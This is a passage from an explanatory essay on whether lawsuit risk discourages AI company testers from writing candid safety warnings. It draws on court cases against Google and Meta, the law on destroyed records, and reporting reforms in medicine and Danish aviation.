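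Federal inquiries have made less information public. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots, before and after release, for harm to children. A year later an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that there was a broader investigation of AI developers. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over Hugging Face. Congressional committees have long maintained that they need not accept lawyer-client privilege, so a determined committee might demand documents that a court would let OpenAI withhold.

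### Does the risk of lawsuits make staff write less?

If a tester writes "this model is not safe to release", that statement may become evidence in a lawsuit. If companies learn that candid memos cost them money, they may tell staff to call instead of writing, or to bring a lawyer into every discussion. The people who approve releases would then have less written information, and investigators would find fewer records.

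There is good evidence that some companies avoid creating records that could be used against them, including Google, which develops AI. In *United States v. Google*, the government's antitrust case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had trained its employees to avoid creating damaging evidence. Staff routinely copied lawyers into messages, and for years many internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them. The case does not show that the testers of Bard or Gemini wrote less than they should have, though they worked for the same company.

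A case involving Meta is a closer comparison. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers on how to handle findings about harm to teenagers. She found that the lawyers had suggested removing or limiting some of the material to reduce Meta's liability. Meta called these ordinary legal discussions and said nobody had deleted any findings.

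The opposing argument is that a missing record also damages a company. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a separate case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato told the jury in 2023 that it could assume the deleted chats would have hurt Google. The jury found against the company, though it might have done so without that instruction. Mehta did not punish Google for its missing chats, because he had already found against it on other evidence.

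Courts mainly penalise companies for destroying records that they had a duty to keep. In federal cases, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. If a company's staff never wrote anything down, it has not destroyed any records. A plaintiff can still argue that a careful company would have recorded such a serious decision, and jurors may agree, but that argument is weaker. The case for liability therefore depends on a separate duty to create records. The European code requires records of key decisions, while SB 53 requires them only to the extent that a company's own framework promises them.

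Even a selfish company can benefit from candid written warnings if they prevent enough harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of releases cause serious harm, and that the company loses 30% of the resulting lawsuits when there is no written warning and 50% when there is one. Without warnings, it loses a lawsuit over 1.5% of its releases. If warnings lead executives to fix enough problems to cut harmful releases to 2.5%, that share falls to 1.25%. If executives mostly ignore the warnings and harmful releases fall only to 4%, the share rises to 2%. With these numbers, the company comes out ahead only if written warnings reduce harmful releases by more than 40%.

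Experience in medicine suggests that openness need not bring more lawsuits. After the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, Kachalia and colleagues reported in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2010. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. It also concerned what doctors told patients, which differs considerably from what a tester writes to an executive.

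Aviation provides better evidence about internal reports. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year on aircraft coming closer together than allowed and similar problems. In 2001, Denmark made these reports confidential and protected controllers who filed them from punishment. The air traffic service received more than 900 reports in the following year. But the reform also made reporting compulsory, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from removing the fear of punishment.

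The Danish combination is still a useful model because it required a report and protected the person who wrote it. California and Illinois protect covered staff from retaliation and keep their reports to the state out of public files. However, neither state requires those staff to record a known defect before a release, and a plaintiff can still try to use whatever the staff write against the company.
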